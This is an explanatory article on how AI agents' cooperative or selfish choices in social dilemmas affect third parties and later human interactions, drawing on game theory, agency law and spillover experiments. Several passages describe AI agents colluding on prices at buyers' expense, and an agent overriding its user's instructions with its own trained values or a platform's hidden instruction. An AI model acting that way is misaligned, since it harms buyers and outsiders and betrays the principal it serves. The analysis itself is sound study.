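# How the cooperative behaviour of AI agents affects people: spillovers into human settings

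## What cooperation, defection and spillover mean

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions towards a goal with some independence. Most agents now run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text, and people use them for tasks such as booking and bargaining. These tasks often involve someone else with their own interests, and the agent can cooperate with that person or take advantage of them. Researchers have begun to study how these choices affect people, including those who never dealt with the agent. Their direct evidence comes mostly from experiments with simple scripted programs or short chats, and much less from current agents.

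A block of flats has one loading bay, which is free on Saturday from eight until noon. Anna is expecting a sofa and Ben a washing machine, and each has told an agent to book a delivery slot. Each agent acts for a principal, which can be a person or an organisation. Here the principals are Anna and Ben. The two agents exchange messages and split the morning, two hours each. Their neighbour Carla, who has no agent, needed the bay for an hour to unload a delivery of her own, but when she checks, the whole morning is booked. Carla is a third party because the exchange affects her, although she neither took part in it nor had an agent acting for her. Economists would call her lost hour an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on a third party rather than on the participants.

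### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose each agent can request either two hours or the whole morning. If both request two hours, both deliveries go smoothly, which is worth 3 points to each principal. If only one requests the whole morning, the booking system favours the larger request, so that agent's principal gets 5 points, while the other gets no delivery and 0 points. If both request the whole morning, the building manager allows each of them one rushed hour, worth 1 point to each principal.

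| Points for Anna, Ben | Ben's agent requests two hours | Ben's agent requests the whole morning |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's agent requests two hours | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Anna's agent requests the whole morning | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story of two arrested accomplices. Cooperating here means choosing what benefits the participants jointly (two hours), while defecting means choosing what benefits oneself at the other's expense (the whole morning).

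In a single round, each side scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. If Ben's agent cooperates, Anna gets 5 points from defection and 3 from cooperation. If Ben's agent defects, she gets 1 from defection and 0 from cooperation. Ben's position is the same, so if both agents follow this reasoning, each side gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would have got from joint cooperation. The same problem arises with other numbers, as long as each side scores most by defecting alone, less from joint cooperation, less again from joint defection and least by cooperating alone. Game theorists use the wider term social dilemma for any situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so.

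The table does not include Carla, who does better when the agents fail to cooperate. If they cooperate, they fill the whole morning and she gets nothing. If both defect, the manager gives out two single hours and two more stay free, so Carla can unload. In these games, "cooperation" covers only the players, and when it benefits them at the expense of third parties, it is called collusion. An LLM's cooperation rate in such a game is therefore not enough to tell whether the people outside the game are better off.

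### Repetition and tit for tat

If the same two agents book the bay every Saturday, a defection this week can lead to a worse result next week. The best-known strategy for repeated play is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a partner that always cooperates scores 30 points, while one that always defects scores 5 points once and then 1 point nine times, for a total of 14. Tit for tat scores 9 against the constant defector, losing only because it cooperated in the first round.

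In theory, a known final round undermines cooperation. Against tit for tat, the best plan over exactly ten rounds is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, for 32 points, because the partner has no eleventh round in which to respond. If both players see this coming, both will defect in the tenth round whatever happens in the ninth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. People mostly don't play that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that behaviour in long games of known length differs little from behaviour in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

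In an open-ended game the players never know which round is the last. Let *p* be the probability that another round follows. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, set it at 0.8, which makes for five rounds on average. With the payoffs above, the expected totals against tit for tat are then:

- constant cooperation: 3 / (1 − *p*) = 15
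- constant defection: 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*) = 9
- alternation, starting with defection: 5 / (1 − *p*²) ≈ 13.9

Constant cooperation scores highest whenever *p* is above two-thirds. Below that, some form of defection scores higher, which is one reason to expect more defection between strangers who meet once than between neighbours. Repetition protects only those who have a move in the next round. Carla has none, so neither agent risks losing anything next Saturday by crowding her out.

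### Four other games

Experiments on people and on LLMs also use four other games, which isolate different parts of social behaviour.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2010) analysed a version in which four players each start with 20 units. Every unit a player pays into a common project returns 0.4 units to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 units while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Everyone ends with 20 units if all keep their money and with 32 if all contribute everything.

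In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. The first player has no financial reason to give anything, since the second cannot reward or punish them.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A person who rejects a low offer gives up money to deny the proposer a larger share, and experimenters use rejections to measure how much unfairness people will put up with.

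In the trust game, the first player can pass any part of a sum of money to the second, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second player then decides how much to send back. The amount passed measures the first player's trust, and the amount returned measures the second player's trustworthiness.

### How an agent's choice reaches people

In the simplest case, an AI agent affects a person it deals with directly. Suppose Ben has no agent and books for himself. If Anna's agent takes the whole morning, Ben loses his delivery, just as he would if a greedy human had taken it.

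The choice affects third parties such as Carla, who took no part in it. They may not even know that an agent made it, which makes it hard for them to object.

An agent can also affect the people its partner meets later. That afternoon another neighbour, Dev, who has never dealt with Anna's agent, asks Ben to swap parking spaces for a day. Ben, still sour about the morning, refuses. Carry-over here means that dealing with a machine changes how a person then treats another person. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, distinguish two causes of it. Behavioural spillover comes from how the earlier partner behaved, as when Ben is short with Dev because the agent was greedy. Emotional spillover comes from the earlier partner being a machine, however it behaved. On that account, even a courteous agent could leave Ben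 a little colder towards Dev, because he felt less empathy for it than he would for a person.

The choice also affects the principal. Anna gains 5 points if her agent is greedy, but she loses her delivery if it is timid and gives way to a rival that demands everything. Ben may later blame Anna for her agent's greed and refuse her a favour.

In general, spillover is any effect that an agent's social choice in one interaction has on people outside it or on other interactions. Carla's lost hour, Dev's refused swap and Ben's later grudge against Anna all count. Ben's lost delivery does not, because it happened inside the exchange.

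### Carry-over between humans

Researchers studied the route from Ben to Dev among humans before they studied it with machines. Fowler and Christakis analysed earlier public goods experiments in which players changed groups after every round and never met the same person twice. Players were anonymous, so they could not repay a former groupmate or build a reputation. Even so, for each extra unit that one groupmate contributed, a player gave about 0.19 units more to a new group in the next round. Low contributions were likewise followed by lower ones.

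Fowler and Christakis traced how contributions influenced other players, both directly and through intermediaries. A contribution in one round raised the giving of people who had never seen it by 0.07 units two rounds later, through someone who had. The influence extended one person further only in a version of the game that let players pay to punish one another. Adding up the direct and indirect effects, they estimated that each extra unit contributed in the first round roughly tripled over the course of the experiment.

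Researchers dispute whether cooperation spreads beyond a person's direct contacts. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), 24 players at a time played in fixed networks, each with the same five neighbours for ten rounds. A computer played some of the positions, always contributing either everything or nothing, and the instructions did not disclose this. People gave more when they were next to a full contributor and less when they were next to a non-contributor. People two steps away from the full contributors gave no more than players in the same positions had given in all-human games, and if anything slightly less. Suri and Watts also objected to how the earlier analysis measured distance, because when players change groups every round, a "step" partly reflects how long one person's habits last, not just how influence passes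 between people.

This objection applies more to the chain beyond Dev than to Dev himself. The 0.19 figure measures how people treated new partners straight after an encounter, which is Ben's situation, and the fixed networks did not test that. In those networks, however, people with two fully cooperative neighbours contributed less than people with one, apparently because they were tempted to rely on their neighbours' generosity. People can therefore exploit a partner that always cooperates, as well as imitate it.

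It is also unclear whether selfishness spreads more readily than generosity. Jordan and colleagues, including Fowler and Christakis, compared fixed networks with fluid ones, in which players could drop neighbours and add new ones. They concluded that selfishness spread in both, while cooperation spread only where the network was fairly fixed. Their explanation was that people in a fluid network cooperate to attract new partners, whatever their current neighbours do. But when they pooled all rounds, defectors with more cooperating neighbours were more likely to switch to cooperation in the fluid network too, so the evidence that selfishness spreads more readily looks weaker than their conclusion suggests.

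Tsvetkova and Macy (2014) studied single acts of help in *The Social Contagion of Generosity*. Online participants could give up a $1 bonus so that a stranger would be invited to take part and earn money. Some participants learned that they had been invited because someone else had donated a bonus, while others learned that the experimenters had invited them. The instructions differed only in that one sentence, which raised the odds of donating sevenfold.

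### Reading an odds ratio

The odds of an action are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 50% chance of cooperating means odds of 1. An odds ratio is the number by which a change in circumstances multiplies those odds. In the second of their two experiments, Harrell and Traeger reported an odds ratio of 0.74 for cooperation with a new human partner after a game against a bot instead of a supposed human. From a 50% baseline, the odds would fall from 1 to 0.74, and the probability would become 0.74 / 1.74, or about 43%. From an 80% baseline, the odds would fall from 4 to 2.96, and the probability would become about 75%. In both cases the odds fall by 26%, but the probability falls by less. The 50% baseline is only an illustration, and the experiment did not observe a drop from 50% to 43%.

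Across Tsvetkova and Macy's experiment, participants donated in 68% of their decisions. Multiplying those odds by seven should raise the share to about 94%, but the share of people donating rose only a little. This is probably because their statistical model gives each person a separate baseline and estimates how the odds change for that person. Most people had settled habits, and only 47 of the 327 who decided more than once ever varied their choice. When most people are firmly inclined one way or the other, even a large change in each person's odds alters few of their choices. Harrell and Traeger used models of the same general type, so the share of their participants who cooperated may have changed by less than the seven points in the worked example.

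## Why an agent's choice reaches people outside the exchange

The argument that the public has a stake in how AI agents treat others has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents face social dilemmas.
2. Their choices in those dilemmas have externalities.
3. One model acts in very many places, so its errors are correlated.
4. People learn norms from those they deal with, including machines.
5. A model's cooperative disposition is therefore a public concern.

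A cooperative disposition is a model's measured tendency to cooperate across a stated set of situations. The term refers only to behaviour, not to motives.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) make a similar argument about advice in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. LLM outputs influence what people decide, those decisions add up to collective outcomes, and the outcomes end up in the training data of later models. They concede that nobody yet knows how often people hand decisions to an LLM, because most studies measure willingness or self-reported use.

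Externalities and scale alone could make an agent's choices a public matter. Carla loses her hour at the loading bay whether or not anybody learns a norm from Anna's agent. The premise about norms extends the argument to people like Dev, but it has the weakest support.

### Dilemmas and outsiders

Agents that shop, book and bargain run into social dilemmas. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes bots that book restaurant tables and resell them for a fee. Each operator gains by booking tables early, but if everyone did it, diners would pay extra for the same number of seats. The restaurant also loses money when a booking isn't resold and nobody turns up.

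But many tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet, involve no dilemma because the agent has nobody to exploit. Businesses can also remove a dilemma by changing the payoffs, as when a restaurant takes a card number and charges for no-shows. Riedl and Desai expect the identity and payment checks of online commerce to stop many bad transactions. They see more risk where an agent can negotiate or make promises before those checks apply.

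An assistant can also affect outsiders without choosing to cooperate or defect. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on assistants built for one user. In one of its cases, private prompts about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation between the people involved. An assistant could cause that sort of trouble even if all its answers were considerate.

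### When cooperation harms buyers

Two shops sell the same good, which costs them 9 per unit, and each has an agent that sets its price. At a price of 10, they sell 100 units between them. The agents then settle on 12, and sales fall to 90. The ten buyers who stop buying valued the good at 11 on average.

| | At a price of 10 | At a price of 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit | 1 × 100 = 100 | 3 × 90 = 270 | +170 |
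| Buyers who stay | | pay 2 more on 90 units | −180 |
| Buyers who leave | gain 1 on each of 10 units | gain nothing | −10 |
| Everyone together | | | −20 |

The 180 passes from buyers to sellers. The net loss of 20 comes from the ten sales that no longer happen, each of an item that cost 9 and would have been worth 11 to its buyer.

The two agents face a social dilemma, and they have cooperated. If the shops split the sales equally, each earns 135 at the higher price and 50 at the lower one. Either could earn close to 270 by charging slightly less than 12 and taking nearly all the customers. The buyers would benefit if one of them did, so they would be better off with two selfish agents than with two that cooperate with each other, just as Carla was. The agents may not need to exchange messages to keep prices high. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) mentions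 the concern that firms which independently adopt similar pricing algorithms may do this without intending to.

### Loyalty and regard for others

Whether the price rise counts as cooperative depends on whose welfare is included. The shops gain 170 from it, but the combined welfare of shops and buyers falls by 20.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses does not settle the matter either. If all 100 buyers had still bought at the higher price, the sellers would have gained 200 and the buyers would have lost 200. The total would not have changed, so an agent would have grounds to object only if it also considered who should have the money.

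An agent that weighs everyone's interests equally also serves its principal poorly. Anna wants her sofa delivered, and if her agent gives the bay to whoever needs it most, she may reasonably switch to another agent. The law has dealt with this problem for centuries, because people have long acted on behalf of others.

Riedl and Desai explain that under American agency law, a human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and must act only for the principal's benefit in that role. Someone sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that a user has asked to buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds two identical ones and picks the more expensive one because its seller is committed to ending animal cruelty and the model's training favoured such values. A human agent who did this would be disloyal. An agent that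 follows a platform's hidden instruction to favour certain sellers would be disloyal too. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where loyalty would break the law.

Outsiders depend heavily on that exception. A pricing agent loyal to its seller would aim for a price of 12, but competition law in most countries forbids sellers to agree on prices. The law is harder to apply when two agents arrive at 12 without any agreement. Carla probably has no legal protection at all.

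Agency law does protect what it calls third parties, but it uses the term for the other side of the deal. That is Ben's position, or a shopkeeper's, and not Carla's. Three of its rules matter here:

- **Disclosure.** If an agent reveals whom it acts for, the contract binds the principal, and the other side can judge whether the principal is able to pay. If the agent keeps quiet, the other side can hold the agent itself to the deal.
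- **Apparent authority.** A principal who gives someone the title of vice-president and matching business cards may have to honour a large order that person signs, even without having authorised it.
- **Warranty of authority.** An agent who goes beyond its authority is liable to the other side for the resulting loss.

Together these rules stop principals from keeping the good bargains and disowning the bad ones. They work partly because a human agent fears a lawsuit, whereas software has no money and nothing to fear. Riedl and Desai suggest that courts may hold developers liable instead, particularly those who hide that an agent exists or whom it works for.

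None of this settles how much regard for outsiders a developer should build into an agent beyond what the law requires. In the phonograph case, building in more leaves the user worse off because of scruples that someone else chose, and the user may never find out.

### Scale and correlated errors

Suppose dealing with a certain model makes people 0.1 percentage points less likely to cooperate with the next person they meet. Nobody would notice this in their own life, but over a million contacts it would lead to about 1,000 fewer cooperative choices.

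The figure is an illustration, and an effect this small would be very hard to measure. If about half of people cooperate anyway, a conventional experiment would need roughly four million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of a few hundred people that finds nothing therefore cannot rule it out, but anyone who appeals to effects this small is relying on something no ordinary experiment could confirm.

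A thousand different models with the same average effect as a single model would also alter 1,000 choices. But errors are less likely to cancel out when every agent runs the same model. Among a million human clerks, some are greedy and others generous, and the differences partly average out. If a model tends to act greedily, its copies are likely to do the same. This also makes the problem easier to fix, since one update can reach every copy.

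The evidence that copies of one model make the same errors is fairly strong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. If *n* forecasters have errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. For ten agents, that is 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was no more accurate than one agent.

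Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 LLMs. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

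Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Employers would want some of that overlap in rankings, because a weak applicant should rank low everywhere.

Jo and colleagues think that such findings depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Two models may get the same question wrong because it is hard, just as two students can both fail the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, the excess correlation between models shrank a great deal, and in some cases turned slightly negative. But their method can understate the correlation, because it treats blind spots shared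 by all the models under study as hard questions. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation all but disappeared, and it returned as they added models from other companies. They could not tell whether question difficulty or shared blind spots explained the results for the market as a whole.

All these studies covered exam answers, forecasts and CVs, not cooperation. A model that is greedy over a loading bay may be generous over prices, and its copies may receive very different instructions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list other things that could stop decisions converging, including personalised systems, culturally diverse models and people's distrust of algorithms.

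### Learning norms from machines

The remaining premise is that people pick up norms from the machines they deal with. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) distinguishes this from carry-over, such as Ben being short with Dev after dealing with Anna's agent. A norm also requires people to share an expectation and repeated encounters to reinforce it. The paper cites Gu and colleagues' proposal of "norm leakage", in which habits formed with conversational AI pass into dealings with people, but notes that their work has not established how long such effects last or how far they spread.

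Attitudes towards machines do seem to change. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots, participants were afterwards more inclined to say it is acceptable for people to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots. The largest shift was in attitudes to sharing intimate information with AI systems. These findings don't show how participants treated other people.

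AI may affect how people treat each other even when they aren't interacting with a machine. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that participants in an experiment might trust or cooperate less merely because they suspect that their partner is an LLM. If they are wrong, a human partner receives less trust or cooperation.

If people do take their norms from machines, the effects on a whole population could be large or small, and it is hard to judge which by intuition. Two formal models describe what would happen.

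### LLMs as judges of reputation

People often help strangers because others will hear about it. Dev helps Ben, and later a third neighbour helps Dev because he has a good reputation. Theorists call this indirect reciprocity, and it depends on how people judge which acts deserve a good reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if people took those judgements from an LLM.

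They began by measuring the judgements. Each of 21 LLMs received 43,200 short prompts in which one person, the donor, helps or refuses to help another, the receiver. The prompt gave the receiver's existing reputation, good or bad, and the LLM had to call the donor good or bad. Nearly all the models agreed that it is good to help a good person and bad to refuse one. They disagreed about how to treat people with a bad reputation. Four textbook norms cover the possibilities, and the last column shows how often people ended up cooperating under each of them in the simulated population:

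| Norm | Donor helps a bad person | Donor refuses a bad person | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-Judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image Score | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

The population has 100 members, who meet at random. Helping lowers the donor's payoff by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*, where *b* is five times *c*. Each member follows one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only members with a good reputation. Those who follow the third are called discriminators. Donors who mean to help fail to do so 1% of the time, and observers misremember a reputation 1% of the time.

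Reputations settle before anyone changes strategy. If *r* is the share of people in good standing and *g* is the chance that the next judgement will be favourable, then *r* changes at the rate *g* − *r* and stops changing when the two are equal. The equations are easiest to follow in a population made up entirely of discriminators who all share the same opinions. They help good receivers and refuse bad ones, so

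*g* = *r* × P(approval after meeting a good receiver) + (1 − *r*) × P(approval after refusing a bad one).

With 1% error rates, someone who meets a person in good standing has about a 98% chance of being judged good under all four norms. Someone who refuses to help a person in bad standing has a 99% chance if the norm excuses such refusals and a 1% chance if it condemns them. At equilibrium, 98% of people are in good standing under Stern-Judging and Simple Standing, but only about 34% are under Image Score and Shunning, because anyone who turns away a cheat looks like a cheat too. Image Score at least lets people recover their good name by helping a bad person, while Shunning condemns them whether they help or refuse.

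Members then compare payoffs. A member's payoff is *b* times the chance of receiving help, minus *c* times the chance of giving it. After comparing payoffs with another member, a person copies that member's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*Δ)), where Δ is how much more the other member earns and *β* is how strongly people respond to such differences. Occasionally a member switches strategy at random. The cooperation figures in the table are long-run averages of this process.

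Most of the LLMs fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, a range that gives cooperation rates of roughly 50% to 75%. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern-Judging. The list of models, which includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now well out of date, so the method will stay useful longer than the ranking.

The ranking also depends on whether everyone shares the same opinion of each person. When members formed private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced almost no cooperation. Under Stern-Judging, if Ben thinks Dev is bad and Carla thinks he is good, they will also disagree about anyone who refuses to help Dev, so disagreements spread. Image Score avoids this because it ignores the receiver's reputation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to Image Score, sustained moderate cooperation.

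Pires and colleagues also told some of the models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, and all of these moved towards Image Score. That shift helps when opinions are private, but when they are public it could reduce cooperation in a population whose LLM had started near Simple Standing. A model told to maximise cooperation can therefore move towards a norm that is wrong for the society it is used in.

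### Machines that give and machines that refuse

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI agents in the ultimatum game make people fairer by offering generous shares or by rejecting low ones.

Their model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who never swap roles. A proposer offers either half of the money or a tenth. A strict receiver rejects anything below half, while a lenient one accepts a tenth. The average payoffs, as shares of the money, are:

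- fair proposer: 0.5
- low proposer: 0.9 × the share of receivers who are lenient
- strict receiver: 0.5 × the share of proposers who are fair
- lenient receiver: the same, plus 0.1 × the share of proposers who offer low

The researchers then add machines that never change their behaviour. Some always offer half, and others always reject any offer below half. People copy better-paid members of their own group, including machines, according to the same kind of probability rule that Pires and colleagues used.

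The payoffs explain most of what follows. Adding machines that make generous offers doesn't change what a human proposer earns, because that depends only on the receivers. They also give human receivers no reason to be strict, since a lenient receiver gets the same generous offer. They can influence people only as an example to copy. Strict machines, by contrast, reject low offers, so proposers earn less from making them.

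When people copied almost at random, one strict machine was enough to bring both groups to fairness in the long run. When people responded very strongly to payoffs, it took about 58 strict machines, and generous machines alone failed in both groups.

Song and colleagues then tried a machine proposer that knows in advance what each receiver will accept, and offers half to strict receivers and a tenth to lenient ones. Lenient receivers earn less, so receivers become strict, and human proposers then have to offer more. About eight of these machines were enough to cause this shift when people responded strongly to payoffs.

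Both of these minimum numbers deserve caution because they are below the break-even point, where a fair offer earns as much as a low one. Alongside 100 lenient people, a fair offer earns more only if there are more than 80 strict machines. With 58, a low offer still earns 0.57 and a fair one 0.50, and at that strength of response a person would copy the worse-paid strategy only about once in a thousand comparisons. For the cleverer proposers, the minimum number is eight machines but the break-even point is 25. The order of the three designs is easier to believe because it follows from the payoffs alone.

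The cleverer machines were also less reliable. When the researchers varied the size of the offers and the strength of people's response to payoffs, these machines led to near-complete fairness in about half of the combinations, compared with about 88% for machines with fixed behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the fixed machines, because their runs could include up to 100 machines in each role, while the runs with cleverer machines had machine proposers only.

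People can also lose out while a machine is making a population fairer. A strict machine rejects a low offer, which leaves both sides with nothing. The cleverer machine offers a tenth only to people who would accept it without complaint, and it makes the population fair by making their leniency costly. Anyone who judged it by a single encounter with a lenient person would call it exploitative.

### What the models assume about people

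Both models assume that people learn from machines, which is disputed. In the reputation model, everyone consults the same LLM and accepts its every verdict, though Pires and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have barely tested whether people follow LLM advice about who deserves help. In the fairness model, people copy a successful machine as readily as a successful person. The models can therefore only show what would follow if people learned from machines in these ways.

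Even if a model produced realistic totals, its assumptions could still be wrong. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared LLM agents with people in a repeated dilemma on a network. The agents could reproduce people's overall pattern of cooperation while following different rules for responding to their neighbours. A simulated population can therefore match the total using the wrong rules and become inaccurate once conditions change. Both formal models also assume that people meet at random, whereas real neighbours meet repeatedly.

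### The objection that people keep machines and humans apart

People may treat machines as a separate category, in which case a greedy agent would change what Ben expects of agents but not what he expects of Dev. Some evidence supports this. People cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. Yasseri and colleagues cite work by Karpus and colleagues (2021) in which people were more willing to exploit machines and felt less guilty about it. In an experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), bots drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but lost that advantage once people knew they were bots. If people feel so little obligation to return a machine's kindness, they may not pass it on to others either.

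People can keep their expectations of machines separate from their expectations of other people only if they know which they are dealing with. If an AI agent took the whole morning but Ben thinks a neighbour did, he will draw conclusions about his neighbours. Disclosure would correct him, but it would also trigger the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine.

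People can also treat machines differently from humans and still be changed by them. Harrell and Traeger's emotional spillover would be an example. Their experiments, in which people play with a bot before they meet a new human partner, test the objection directly. Yasseri and colleagues point to two other studies. Duderstadt and colleagues (2022) looked at whether norms that people learn from non-human agents have lasting effects on their perceptions. Shirado and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles towards each other, and found that automatic steering made the drivers less likely to take turns giving way, even after the researchers switched it off.

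## Experiments where people play with a machine and then with a person

Harrell and Traeger tested for carry-over in two studies, in which 4,171 American adults made 83,411 choices. They preregistered both studies, recording their questions, sample sizes and exclusion rules before collecting data.

If people behave worse after playing with a greedy machine, the cause could be its greed (behavioural spillover) or the fact that it was a machine (emotional spillover). Testing only a greedy machine would not have separated the two. Harrell and Traeger point out that an earlier experiment on unfair AI allocations left this open because it had no neutral or generous machine for comparison.

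### Two games in a row

Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner and then ten with another. Before the first game, they learned that their partner was either a robot or another participant. In both cases the partner was really a computer program, which followed one of four scripts:

- always cooperate
- always defect
- choose at random
- tit for tat

Harrell and Traeger randomly assigned people to eight groups, one for each combination of two labels and four scripts. They deliberately told some people that their bot partner was human, and revealed the deception at the end. Real human partners would have played differently from the bots, so any later difference between the groups might have come from how the partners played rather than from the label.

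The instructions made clear that the partner in the second game was another participant. This was true for all but about 4% of participants, who unknowingly played a tit-for-tat program because nobody else was free.

This design separates emotional spillover from behavioural spillover. Comparing people who played with the same script under different labels shows the emotional kind, and comparing people who played with different scripts under the same label shows the behavioural kind.

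### How people treated the second partner

In the first game, people cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot (odds ratios of 0.35 in Study 1 and 0.52 in Study 2). The table shows how the first partner affected cooperation with the second, as odds ratios with 95% intervals in brackets. Ratios below 1 mean less cooperation.

| First partner | Compared with | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
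| Bot label | human label | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.64) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.89) |
| Tit for tat | random choices | 3.11 (2.09 to 4.56) | 1.93 (1.51 to 2.38) |
| Constant cooperation | random choices | 1.86 (1.24 to 2.66) | 1.60 (1.26 to 1.98) |
| Constant defection (trend over the rounds) | random choices | 0.66 (0.55 to 0.80) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.96) |

People who had played a bot cooperated less with the next person, whatever script the bot had followed. In Study 1 the gap widened as the second game went on. Harrell and Traeger also found that, among people who had not yet defected, those who had played a bot defected at a rate 55% higher in Study 1 and 39% higher in Study 2.

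People who had faced constant defection began the second game about as cooperatively as those whose partner had chosen at random. They then cooperated less, from round 3 in Study 1 and by round 4 in Study 2, and the difference lasted. The two cooperative scripts increased cooperation from the start of the second game. The increase lasted in Study 1, but in Study 2 it had disappeared by about round 3 after constant cooperation and round 5 after tit for tat.

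In the second game, the scripts' effects did not differ significantly between the two labels. This counts against the objection that people don't carry over behaviour from machines to humans as they do between humans. If that were so, a greedy bot should have affected their treatment of the next person less than a greedy human would. However, detecting a difference between two effects takes a much larger sample than detecting either effect alone, so these studies could have missed a modest difference.

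If label and script act independently, their odds ratios can be multiplied. In Study 2, people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot would then have about 1.4 times the odds of cooperating (0.74 × 1.93) of people who had played with a supposed human who chose at random. For people who had played with a supposed human who used tit for tat, the odds would be 1.93 times those of the same comparison group.

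A partner who chooses at random is an odd benchmark, though, because people cooperated with it less and less during the first game, which may have made them less cooperative in the second. Nobody in either study played the second game without the first, so the results can't show whether tit for tat raised later cooperation or the random partner lowered it. Similarly, the label results could mean that playing with a partner labelled as a bot lowers later cooperation or that playing with one labelled as human raises it.

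### Why the second study changed the pairing

In Study 1, both players in the second game came from the same group. Someone who had just faced a constantly defecting bot, for instance, played someone else who had too. Each reacted to the other's lower cooperation, which could magnify the first game's effect. Harrell and Traeger paired people in Study 2 regardless of whom they had played before, so Study 2's figures are closer to the effect on one person.

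This may explain much of the gap between the two studies. If each player brings an effect of 0.74 into the game and the effects multiply, the combined effect is 0.55, which is inside Study 1's interval. The same calculation gives 3.7 for tit for tat and 2.6 for constant cooperation, which are also inside the intervals. This check is rough because one player's mood may not have its full effect on the other's choices.

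Which pairing is more realistic depends on how many people have dealt with the same machine. Dev has never dealt with Anna's agent, so his encounter with Ben is like Study 2. If everyone in the building had spent the week bargaining with copies of one greedy model, their encounters with each other would be more like Study 1.

Study 1 also had weaker random assignment. Harrell and Traeger assigned whole sessions of about 50 people to one of eight groups, with only about five sessions in each group. Anything peculiar to a session, such as the time of day, could have affected the results. Their statistical model allowed for differences between participants and between pairs, but not between sessions, so the intervals for Study 1 are probably too narrow. In Study 2, they assigned people individually.

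### Whether people believed the second partner was human

After both games, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed each partner was "a real person". In Study 1, those who had played a bot rated their second partner 0.29 points lower than the others did. They may have cooperated less because they mistook a human for another bot. If so, the result would reflect the machine penalty rather than a change in how they treat people.

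Harrell and Traeger suspected that the pairing was partly to blame. Two people who had each just faced a defecting bot might start by defecting on each other, and each might conclude that the new partner was also a bot. In Study 2, which used mixed pairs, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, yet people who had played a bot still cooperated less. Mistaking the new partner for a bot is therefore unlikely to explain the Study 2 result. The main findings held in both studies after adjusting for suspicion, but people gave their ratings only after the second game, so the ratings partly reflect how that partner had played.

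Many participants also seem to have doubted the human label. In Study 1, participants whose first partner was supposedly human rated that partner only 2.4 points more real than participants with a bot rated theirs, out of a possible difference of 6 points. The label might have had a larger effect if everyone had believed it.

### Empathy as part of the explanation

In Study 2, Harrell and Traeger tested whether lower empathy for a bot could explain the label's effect. They measured empathy after participants learned what their first partner was but before play began. Participants answered seven questions, including whether they felt compassionate and whether they were trying to see the world through the partner's eyes.

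People facing a bot scored 0.91 points lower on empathy on average, and each additional point was associated with 12% higher odds of cooperating with the second partner. When Harrell and Traeger added empathy to their model, the odds ratio for the bot label rose from 0.74 to 0.82, with an interval of 0.72 to 1.00.

Empathy accounts for roughly a third of the effect. Odds ratios multiply, so this share is calculated from their logarithms, which are about −0.30 for 0.74 and −0.20 for 0.82.

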